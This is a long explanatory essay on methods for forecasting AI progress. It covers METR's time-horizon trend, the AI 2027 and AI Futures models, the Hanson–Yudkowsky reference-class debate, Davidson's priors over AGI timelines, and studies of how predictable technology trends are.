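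Researchers who see the same evidence may still disagree about what it means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Researchers at both organizations remained quite unsure how to put that evidence together. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated progress on Anthropic's own capability index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, but could not determine the cause.

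The blogger nostalgebraist replied in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the speed-up was visible in Epoch's public index without any internal data. It looked much like OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when that company introduced reasoning models, so Anthropic may simply have got the same boost later. If that's right, METR's access did little to help detect the speed-up, though it may still help explain it.

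### Building an inside-view model

People can read the same evidence very differently, so it helps when forecasters write down how they get from evidence to a date. The best-known attempt is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, one of the model's main builders, had become known through forecasting competitions. Although people with both backgrounds worked on the model, it used the inside view.

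The model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. One version starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The forecaster has to supply four main inputs:

- the current horizon
- the time it takes to double
- the horizon a superhuman coder would need
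- whether later doublings come faster than earlier ones

The model then allows for AI speeding up its own development. Since nobody knows the inputs exactly, the forecaster gives a range for each, and a computer draws values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of dates.

The last of the four inputs has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose the horizon is now 15 minutes and the next doubling takes 4.5 months. The table compares doublings that all take the same time with doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before. Both cases ignore any help from AI.

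| Horizon to reach | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hours (about six working weeks) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 16,384 hours (about eight working years) | 16 | 72 months | 37 months |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

In the right-hand column, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is always less than 45. Choosing a required horizon of years instead of weeks therefore moves the forecast date by only eight months.

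One of the main objections in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, is that the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today, because it assumes shrinking doubling times. If the horizon in the example were less than one second instead of 15 minutes, AI would need ten more doublings to reach eight working years, but the model would delay that date by only about five months. titotal thought AI 2027 gave little justification for an assumption with such a strong effect. The blogger also found that the model fitted METR's past measurements poorly when run backwards, and that a widely shared graph did not show the curve the model used.

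Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some real mistakes, which they would mostly fix, and paid a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and challenged critics to build something better. They argue that doubling times should shrink because the skills needed for longer tasks overlap more and more. Someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, and an AI that could handle tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time would never reach. This is a reason to expect doublings to speed up eventually, but we can't infer from it when that will start or how large the speedup will be.

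In December 2025 the project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which follows the research process more closely. In the new model, programmers and AI systems supply coding labour, which along with computing power determines how many experiments a company can run. "Research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, determines how much the company learns from them. What it learns makes training more efficient, which produces better AI systems. Those systems write more of the code and later take over choosing the experiments, so research gets faster. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, which counteracts some of the speedup.

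Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simpler formula that shows how much the balance between labour and computing power matters:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI makes labour ten times as plentiful but computing power stays the same, progress becomes only about 3.5 times as fast, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. If computing power also grows tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. Tadepalli applied this reasoning to METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. After accounting for the extra computing power Anthropic would have had reason to buy, Tadepalli put AI's share at less than 50%.

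In the AI Futures Model, the date of full coding automation depends mostly on how fast the time horizon grows and how long a horizon full automation requires. Later progress depends more on research taste and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The model's date for full coding automation was several years later than its predecessor's, largely because the team assumed smaller gains from partly automated research. By spring 2026 the team had moved its own dates earlier again.

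Shifts of several years within a few months show how sensitive the forecast is to its assumptions, but an explicit model lets other people see which assumption moved the date. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) cuts the AI Futures Model down to eight parameters. Because Kwa started from the same model, his date doesn't independently support the project's forecasts, but his work does suggest that a forecast of this kind needs far less detail than the original model contains.

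A simpler model can still share a mistaken assumption with the original. An Alignment Forum commenter, popst, suggests that the recent acceleration could be temporary, because companies are expanding methods that started from a very low base and are much more expensive to scale. If so, a model that carried the recent growth rate forward would give dates that are too early, no matter how carefully the later steps were modeled. Later grading of *AI 2027* against events tests its near-term predictions better than it tests these steps.

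### When to trust an insider's intuition

Most insiders don't build models like this. Their sense of where the field is going comes from years of training AI systems and seeing what works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein examined when to trust such intuition. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, and Klein for studying experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. They agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that cues the expert can notice reliably predict later outcomes. The expert also needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues.

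Fire commanders can meet both conditions, because fires behave in fairly consistent ways and commanders soon find out if they were wrong. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback, but prices are too irregular for them to learn much from it. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, and that professionals can have skill at one part of their job and none at another.

AI researchers seem to be in that position. Here is how four typical questions measure up:

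| Question | Regular environment? | Prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| What loss will this training run reach? | Mostly | Yes, within weeks or months |
| How will the next model score on a familiar benchmark? | Partly | Yes, within months |
| When will AI do all of a company's coding? | Unknown | No |
| How will AI change employment? | Weakly | Slow and hard to interpret |

Insiders should do best on the first question. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to small training runs, use them to predict the results of larger ones, and then learn whether they were right. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Even this pattern has limits, since someone relying on three years of OpenAI's own curve would not have been prepared for 2026.

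Predicting what a model can do at a given loss is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. That may be an exaggeration, but a researcher could be good at predicting loss and still be poor at predicting when a model will prove a famous theorem. Insiders have no special practice at predicting how AI will affect employment, and an economist who has studied earlier technologies is likely to know more of the relevant cues.

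Feedback on short-term forecasts doesn't settle long-term questions either. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an earlier survey in which 413 people forecast how AI would progress in 2025. Those who expected AI to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. An insider's excellent record at predicting next year's benchmarks may therefore be little help in deciding whose date for human-level AI to believe.

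### Researchers' forecasts and executives' statements

A researcher's forecast differs from a chief executive's speech, though news reports often treat both as the view from inside the labs. A researcher who joins LEAP answers a defined question with a probability or a number, and the organisers eventually score the answer. A chief executive is talking to investors, customers, regulators and possible recruits, usually without defining terms. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Whether that came true depends on whether one counts code at Anthropic, at all software companies or everywhere. Lab leaders also tend to give earlier dates than other experts do, so treating their speeches as the opinion of AI researchers gives a distorted picture.

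Senior people do know a great deal, though, and their statements can contain information. According to tokenfeed, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, Pachocki called AI progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". The loss figures released in November suggest that he had good grounds for the promise. But a company without such grounds might have promised the same thing at a product launch, so listeners couldn't tell how much weight to give it.

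The objection from commercial interest is strongest for promises of this kind and weaker for disclosures that hurt the company, as Pachocki's figures did by informing competitors. OpenAI still had an interest in publishing them, since evidence of rapid progress also attracts investors, and it chose both the test and the moment to publish. But measurements are specific enough for critics to question, as Ord and gw did within days.

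Commercial interest can also make insiders say too little. Anthropic's redactions removed evidence about how fast its research was going, and a company that has found a better training method has a strong reason not to disclose it. So we can't correct for commercial interest by moving every insider's predicted date a few years later.

Owning shares in an AI company might still influence what its employees sincerely believe, even when they answer anonymously. Kokotajlo is a partial counterexample. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose his equity rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and he kept forecasting early dates. Money doesn't explain those forecasts well, though he may have joined OpenAI because he already expected AI to advance quickly.

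## Choosing past cases to set a base rate for AI

If nobody gets much practice at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster might sensibly set theory aside and look at how similar cases turned out. Kahneman's curriculum team had an obvious set of cases, because many other teams had written curricula, but AI has no such obvious set. Researchers have been trying to build it since the 1950s, which makes it look like other ambitious technologies, but it could also begin a new era of economic growth or be the first new kind of intelligence since humans. Each description puts AI in a different reference class and leads to a different forecast, a difficulty statisticians call the reference class problem.

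| AI compared with | Past cases | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier predictions of human-level AI | The 15 in Armstrong and Sotala's database whose dates had passed by 2012, all wrong | Near dates are usually too early |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam power, electricity, computers | Large effects that spread over decades |
| Jumps in economic growth | The rise of farming and of industry | An economy that doubles in weeks or months |
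| New ways of producing complex designs | The origin of life, the rise of humans | A break with all earlier trends |

None of these comparisons is absurd, but they all have problems. A forecaster could just as easily replace the old predictions that failed with cases like the Olympiad gold medal, which came sooner than most XPT participants expected, and conclude that AI progress usually comes sooner than predicted. Steam power and electricity changed work enormously, but neither could do research. The growth jumps and the new ways of producing designs add up to only a handful of cases.

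### Hanson's growth transitions

The economist Robin Hanson made one of the best-known attempts to forecast AI from past cases. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he used "singularity" to mean a sudden jump in the rate of growth. He complained that nearly everyone who wrote about one imagined in detail how it might happen, and forgot how quickly errors build up in that kind of reasoning. Hanson looked instead at earlier jumps and counted about four: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

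In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson's main critic, Yudkowsky (2010), lists Hanson's estimates of the doubling time in each era of growth. The speed-ups below follow from these estimates.

| Era | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | Human population | 230,000 years | 148 times |
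| Farming | Number of farmers | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | The economy | About 15 years | 57 times |

The range is close to the 60 to 250 times that Hanson gave in an *IEEE Spectrum* article, quoted in *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008). If AI sped up growth by this much again, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months instead of every 15 years. Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which is faster than the result from these rounded figures. He thought the world was perhaps already overdue for such a change and would be substantially overdue within a century.

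Ten years earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had also studied the history of growth but reached a later date. He modelled growth since 10,000 BC through the supply of and demand for investment capital, and put the next shift about a century and a half away. Forecasters who use only economic history still have to choose what to measure.

Hanson used the same cases to forecast who would benefit. The first to adopt each new way of growing gained an advantage, but that advantage shrank each time. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. He therefore gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

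Hanson expected people to reject his method. He thought they liked inside views because these let them show off what they know. He expected them to defend those views by arguing that AI was an exception, as people had once argued about the dotcom economy.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works better on some problems. In one experiment he describes, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. A student who handed in the last three essays a day or two before the deadline will probably do so again, whatever the plan for the next one. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many drawn. The new case resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble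 each other, and much the same causes operate each time.

Yudkowsky doesn't think farming and self-improving AI belong in the same class. A LessWrong user called taw had put the singularity in a class with beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had put it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky could have put it with the origin of life, and concluded that anyone who expects things to carry on as before will look far too cautious. He calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". People will find out which class was right only after the outcome, when they no longer need a forecast. If AI transforms everything, they will say that it was like the origin of life. If growth speeds up across the whole economy, they will say it was like farming, and if nothing much happens, like a failed prophecy.

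*The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky's first reply to Hanson in 2008, treats arguments about which past cases to use as a warning sign. When people can't agree on what a new thing resembles, it may not resemble anything closely enough for a base rate to help. The LessWrong wiki page *Inside/Outside View* says the dispute has no resolution except "I'm taking my reference class and going home!" People who disagree about how AI would improve itself can at least examine the mechanism and make testable claims.

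Yudkowsky's alternative depends on how well people understand the parts of a problem. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, notes that engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they could predict each part precisely. Nobody understands intelligence that well, so for AI he settles for a "weak inside view", which draws only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side. For instance, he argues that technology should progress faster if minds that ran a million times as fast as human brains took over engineering, but he won't say how much faster. This caution makes the method safer but much less useful for predicting dates.

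The dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* includes a good argument for Hanson's side. If people may reject a reference class whenever they notice an important difference, every manager of a late software project will find one in their own project. Yudkowsky answers that common sense can distinguish a new kind of process from one more software project, but overconfident managers also believe they are using common sense.

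Hanson denied that he had picked his cases for a superficial resemblance. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he argues that whether two things are similar depends on the question. A hammer's volume and mass matter to someone who has to carry it, while its texture and colour matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. For questions about growth, Hanson trusts concepts that thousands of researchers have tried out on other cases over decades, and distrusts those that Yudkowsky had largely worked out for himself. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far* summarises his advice as avoiding new concepts that deal only with distant things. *Vet Abstractions* repeats this criticism and applies it to discussions of AI risk in general.

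Yudkowsky replied that choosing a concept already takes causal reasoning, and that anyone who uses one word for brains, farming, industry and AI has nearly assumed the conclusion. He also asked Hanson how someone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well.

When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his pattern broke, Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half. A simple calculation leads to a similar figure. If the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the three in the table, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four, so there is a 50% chance that it will be larger than all three or smaller than all three. In a discussion of *While I’ve written on this many times before*,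 a later restatement of Hanson's position, a commenter likewise objects that three data points are little evidence of how long the next transition will take. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks for a rule for when to extrapolate from growth eras at all, since nobody would use them to judge whether one huge bomb could cause human extinction.

Hanson's cases are therefore weak evidence even if he chose the right class, but that doesn't make Yudkowsky's reasoning reliable. In 2008, both were mainly considering AI that programmers would write by hand or copy from human brains, and Hanson guessed that copied brains would come first. The leading systems of 2026 instead learned most of their abilities from huge amounts of data. A forecast based on growth rates at least doesn't depend on correctly guessing how AI will be built.

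### What people mean by "outside view"

Kokotajlo had recommended the outside view in his earlier work on the Good Judgment Project, but in 2021 he argued that people should stop using the phrase. He had heard it applied to many different methods:

- counting how often something happened in similar cases
- continuing a trend
- averaging the answers from several methods
- shifting a forecast to make up for a suspected bias
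- deferring to surveys, markets or majority opinion
- distrusting claims that sound like science fiction
- starting from a low probability because the event feels rare

Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of things people call inside views.

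Kokotajlo's main worry was that the experiments on planning had tested the use of similar cases, but people were crediting other methods with its success. Suppose a forecaster suspects that people in AI are biased towards early dates and adds ten years to their estimate. The ten years came from intuition, though the adjustment may sound like taking the outside view, and the forecaster hasn't looked for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo didn't object to most of the methods, but he wanted people to say which one they were using.

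Yudkowsky doubted that new vocabulary would help, because people would call everything reference class forecasting. He proposed a test: if the new case differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from each other, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. But Hanson's class already contains animal brains and factories, and AI may well differ less from factories than animal brains do. A very mixed class can pass the test and still be too varied to give a precise forecast. Another commenter thought analogy and reference class forecasting differed only in degree, since even people who predict this year's Christmas shopping from previous years have to decide how many years to count.

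A longer reply defended the phrase. Most of the methods on the list do rely on a statistical pattern rather than a model of what causes the outcome. Participants in Tetlock's tournaments also had many reference classes to choose from for each question, and the good forecasters seem to have managed. This is a fair point about questions that close within a year, but it is weaker for the date of human-level AI, where forecasters get no feedback on their choice. The same commenter liked saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which would at least remind people that somebody chose the class.

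### Davidson's calculation

Critics can check a base rate more easily when the forecaster names the class of past cases and shows the arithmetic. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this for AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual starting date for AI research, and has since learned only how much effort is going into the field and that nobody has built AGI. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

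He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The forecaster treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After 64 failed years, the probability of success is 1/66 in the next year and 20% in the 16 years to 2036. But at the start of research, the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 98% chance by 2020, which is far too optimistic.

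Davidson therefore allowed the chance of success in the first year, which he called the first-trial probability, to be much lower. Call it 1/N. In the version he prefers, AGI has about a 50% chance of arriving within the first N years. After m failed years, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(N + m). The probability of n more failures in a row is then:

(N + m − 1)/(N + m) × (N + m)/(N + m + 1) × … × (N + m + n − 2)/(N + m + n − 1)

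Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves a short formula:

chance of success within n years = 1 − (N + m − 1)/(N + m + n − 1)

At the end of 2020, m was 64 and n was 16. If today's systems fall short of Davidson's definition, then at the end of 2026 m is 70 and n is 10.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
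| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/50 | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Davidson favoured first-trial probabilities between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He based them on classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. He called these choices highly subjective. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that the same prior should work for other technologies in those classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. This comparison is useful because anyone who finds the resulting figure implausible for mind reading needs to explain why it is reasonable for AGI.

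Decades of failure lower the estimated chance of AGI less than one might expect. An initial annual chance of 1/300 falls only to 1/364 after 64 years without success. Davidson concluded in 2021 that the field's failure so far can't be the main reason to put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. Anyone with a forecast that low must have expected from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

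The last two columns show that every estimate fell from 2020 to 2026, because six of the 16 years had passed without AGI. The calculation cannot include progress over those years, such as AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Davidson meant his figures as a prior, a starting probability that forecasters would revise with other evidence.

### Counting effort instead of years

Counting in calendar years gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. The faster either grows, the more trials there are in a decade.

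Suppose each doubling of computing power is one trial, 30 doublings have passed without AGI, and N is 100. If computing power doubles every two years, the next decade contains five trials and the formula gives a 3.7% chance of AGI. If it doubles every six months, the decade contains 20 trials and the chance is 13.4%.

Davidson's own results from 2021, again for AGI by 2036, show a similar pattern. For the last column, Davidson used the high first-trial probability but started counting failures in 2000, assuming that serious work on AGI began only then.

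| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| More research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| More computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Switching from years to computing power nearly quadruples the central estimate, but the higher figure is no longer a pure outside view. To use it, a forecaster has to predict how fast computing power will grow and believe that more computing power brings AGI closer. That belief is a theory about how AI works, which is the kind of theory Hanson wanted to avoid.

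Davidson combined the different versions by giving each a starting weight, then shifting weight away from those that had made the lack of AGI by 2020 unlikely. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights on Laplace's rule and on the calendar-year version with N at 300. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of 64 years of failure is 1.5%, compared with 82% under the other version, so Laplace's rule keeps only about 2% of the weight. Davidson's combined estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, but he set the starting weights by intuition, and other choices that he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036.

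A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, objected that no event clearly counts as a "first trial", so its probability means nothing. Davidson's report explains that the trials are a convenient way to spread probability over the amount of effort AGI might need, and that a forecaster could write down that spread directly. This answers the mathematical objection, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and one of 1/100, which affects the result more than anything else in the model.

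### When reference classes work

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, turned the outside view into a practical way to set budgets. Faster Than Normal's *Planning Fallacy* describes a 2003 study in which he, Mette Holm and Søren Buhl analysed 258 transport projects in 20 countries and found that nine out of ten had cost more than planned.

To use the method, a planner collects finished projects of the same kind, works out how far each went over budget, and ranks the overruns. Suppose ten past railways went over by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 120%, and engineers estimate that a new one will cost £100 million. An extra 60% would have been enough for eight of the ten, so a planner who wants roughly an 80% chance of staying within budget asks for £160 million, without needing to know what will go wrong this time.

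*The Outside View isn't magic* cites people's underestimates of how long projects take as an almost perfect example of the outside view's strength. Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends the outside view for personal plans and some small organisations, but not for "messes on the scale of the Denver International Airport". Flyvbjerg's figures suggest that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic, at least about transport, since overruns on big projects were common enough for planners to allow for them.

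The date of AGI is much harder to forecast this way. A railway planner can learn from many finished railways, but nobody has built an AGI. Railway overruns are measured in money, while people disagree about what would count as AGI. Railways also tend to go over budget for similar reasons from one decade to the next, whereas the methods and funding of AI research have changed enormously since 1956, and AI systems now do part of the work. A planner can also check the method by seeing whether about 80% of later projects stay within their new budgets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can find out which reference class for AGI works best.

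Narrower questions about AI are more like the railway. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A forecaster can estimate how long a new benchmark will last from how long earlier ones lasted. The comparison is imperfect because designers try to make each new test harder than the last, but there are many past benchmarks, and how long they lasted is easy to measure.

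### Starting from a weak base rate

Even a rough base rate for AGI can make forecasters state how strong they think their other evidence is. Davidson's central value gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, or odds of 1 to 37. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if AGI were coming by 2036 than if it were not. Someone who thinks recent progress is 20 times more likely if AGI is coming by then gets odds of 20 to 37, or a probability of 35%. The same evidence raises a starting probability of 0.9% to 16% and one of 7.8% to 63%, so the starting probability still makes a large difference.

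This is also a check on overconfidence. To get from 2.6% to 90%, a forecaster has to think the evidence is about 330 times more likely if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it is not. That may be a fair reading of what AI can now do, but it is a strong claim, and anyone who gives 90% should be ready to defend either it or a higher starting point. A sceptic who stays at 2.6% should likewise be ready to defend treating everything AI has achieved since 1956 as equally likely whether or not AGI is coming by 2036.

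Forecasters can use reference classes to test individual arguments as well as dates. In the years before Kokotajlo's post, some people argued that AI had reached insect-level intelligence around when computers matched the power of an insect's brain, and that human-level AI should therefore arrive around when computers match a human brain. Someone replying to Kokotajlo pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had already seen insect-level intelligence in AI around 1990, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 1998, had dated it to the 1970s. If clever people keep having this impression about the machines of different decades, it is weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. AI has advanced quickly since then, so people who believed the argument may still have had better dates than those who rejected it.

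## Extrapolating AI's own trends

Forecasters who can't agree on which other technologies AI resembles could use AI's own record instead. Some of the results from years of testing AI systems fall close to a straight line on a suitable graph. A forecaster can extend the line to estimate when AI will reach a given score, without comparing AI to steam power or explaining how labs improve their models. The forecaster still needs a measurement worth extending and some reason to think the line will continue.

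People disagree about whether extrapolating AI's own trends counts as an outside view, since the past results all come from the case the forecaster is trying to predict. Kahneman's curriculum team extrapolated from its own early pace without considering how often other teams kept theirs up. Forecasters can take an outside view of the trend itself by checking how far off such extrapolations usually are across many technologies.

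### METR's time horizon

One of the best-known trends in AI is METR's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires skilled professionals to do more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software. A task's length is usually the average time taken by those who succeed at it. An AI model then attempts each task six times. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates.

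tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5's time horizons in August 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% horizon doesn't mean it had an even chance on every two-hour task.

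*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, but 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend, so a forecaster can use the same doubling times for it.

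On 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. To estimate when it will reach eight hours, a full working day, the forecaster first works out how many doublings that takes:

doublings needed = log₂(8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.4

This takes about 17 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 10 months if it doubles every four. But on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Both dates are earlier if the extrapolation starts from that model.

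| Starting point | Doublings to 8 hours | Date at 7 months each | Date at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, 20 April 2026 | 2.4 | September 2027 | February 2027 |
| 3.1 hours, 8 May 2026 | 1.4 | February 2027 | October 2026 |

LEAP's participants answered the same question that spring. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. All three are later than any date in the table.

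The experts seem to have taken the trend into account. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time gives from a start of 1.5 hours. But going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 more doublings, and their median forecast put eight hours at least three years later. Together, the two medians imply growth that follows the trend for eight months and then slows to one doubling about every two and a half years. The medians come from separate questions, so few individual experts may have reasoned exactly this way.

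Doubt about the trend could explain part of the delay. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the trend continues and a 40% chance that progress stalls for many years. Their median is the date by which they think an eight-hour horizon is 50% likely to have arrived. That requires an 83% chance of arrival by then if the trend continues, because 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. So their median can be well after the date on the trend line, even though they think the trend will probably hold.

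The short-term forecasts were still too cautious. Mythos Preview came within 18 minutes of the experts' end-of-year median before the survey closed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses Epoch AI's capability index to estimate what METR's tests would show for later models, and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. METR did not measure that figure, and Naam presents it to argue that such figures mislead people. But if it is roughly right, AI passed the eight-hour mark before the earliest date in the table.

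A trend forecast also depends on how accurately METR measures the current horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. An error that large would shift the predicted date by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

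Some doublings may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a 30-minute task was barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who measured the doubling time while horizons were below 30 minutes should have expected a slowdown afterwards. But the 80% horizon rose from GPT-5's 25 minutes to more than three hours in nine months, or about one doubling every three months. METR revised its tests in between, so this rate is approximate.

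### How well cost trends have held up

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extrapolation on cost records for technologies as different as transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They picked a past year, measured the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, and assumed that it would continue. Repeating this for every possible starting year and number of years ahead gave 8,212 forecasts for 53 technologies.

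Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and later years don't cancel the shock out. If the forecaster uses m years of changes to predict the cost τ years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate over time. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. With five years of data, the typical error is five times as large ten years ahead as it is one year ahead, and about nine times as large twenty years ahead.

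The forecast errors grew with time much as the formula predicts. The squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good years tended to follow good years. Some trends did break, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Over the longest forecast periods, progress was slightly slower than predicted.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that had not clearly become cheaper over the full period of the data. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop, so the study is better evidence of how steadily successful technologies improve than of how often improvement stops for good.

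Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Measured in natural logarithms, the relationship was roughly:

typical yearly shock = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

For a technology that improves at a rate of 0.1 a year, as solar modules did, the formula gives a shock of about 0.1, or one year's progress. For transistors, which improved at 0.5 a year, it gives 0.4, or about ten months' progress. So forecasts of a fast-moving technology's cost can be far off, but forecasts of when it will reach a given cost are no worse than for a slow-moving one.

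A seven-month doubling time is a rate of 1.19 a year, faster than that of any of the 53 technologies. If the relationship still held at that speed, and for test results as well as costs, a 17-month forecast based on six years of data would typically be off by a year or somewhat more in either direction. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 is well within that margin of September 2027, but the experts' forecast of 2030 is harder to reconcile with that date.

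Wright's law treats growing production as the cause of falling costs, which drop by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Forecasters can use it to predict costs from production instead of extrapolating them over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that they usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount. When production grows steadily, the two methods give nearly the same forecast, so including the cause adds little information.

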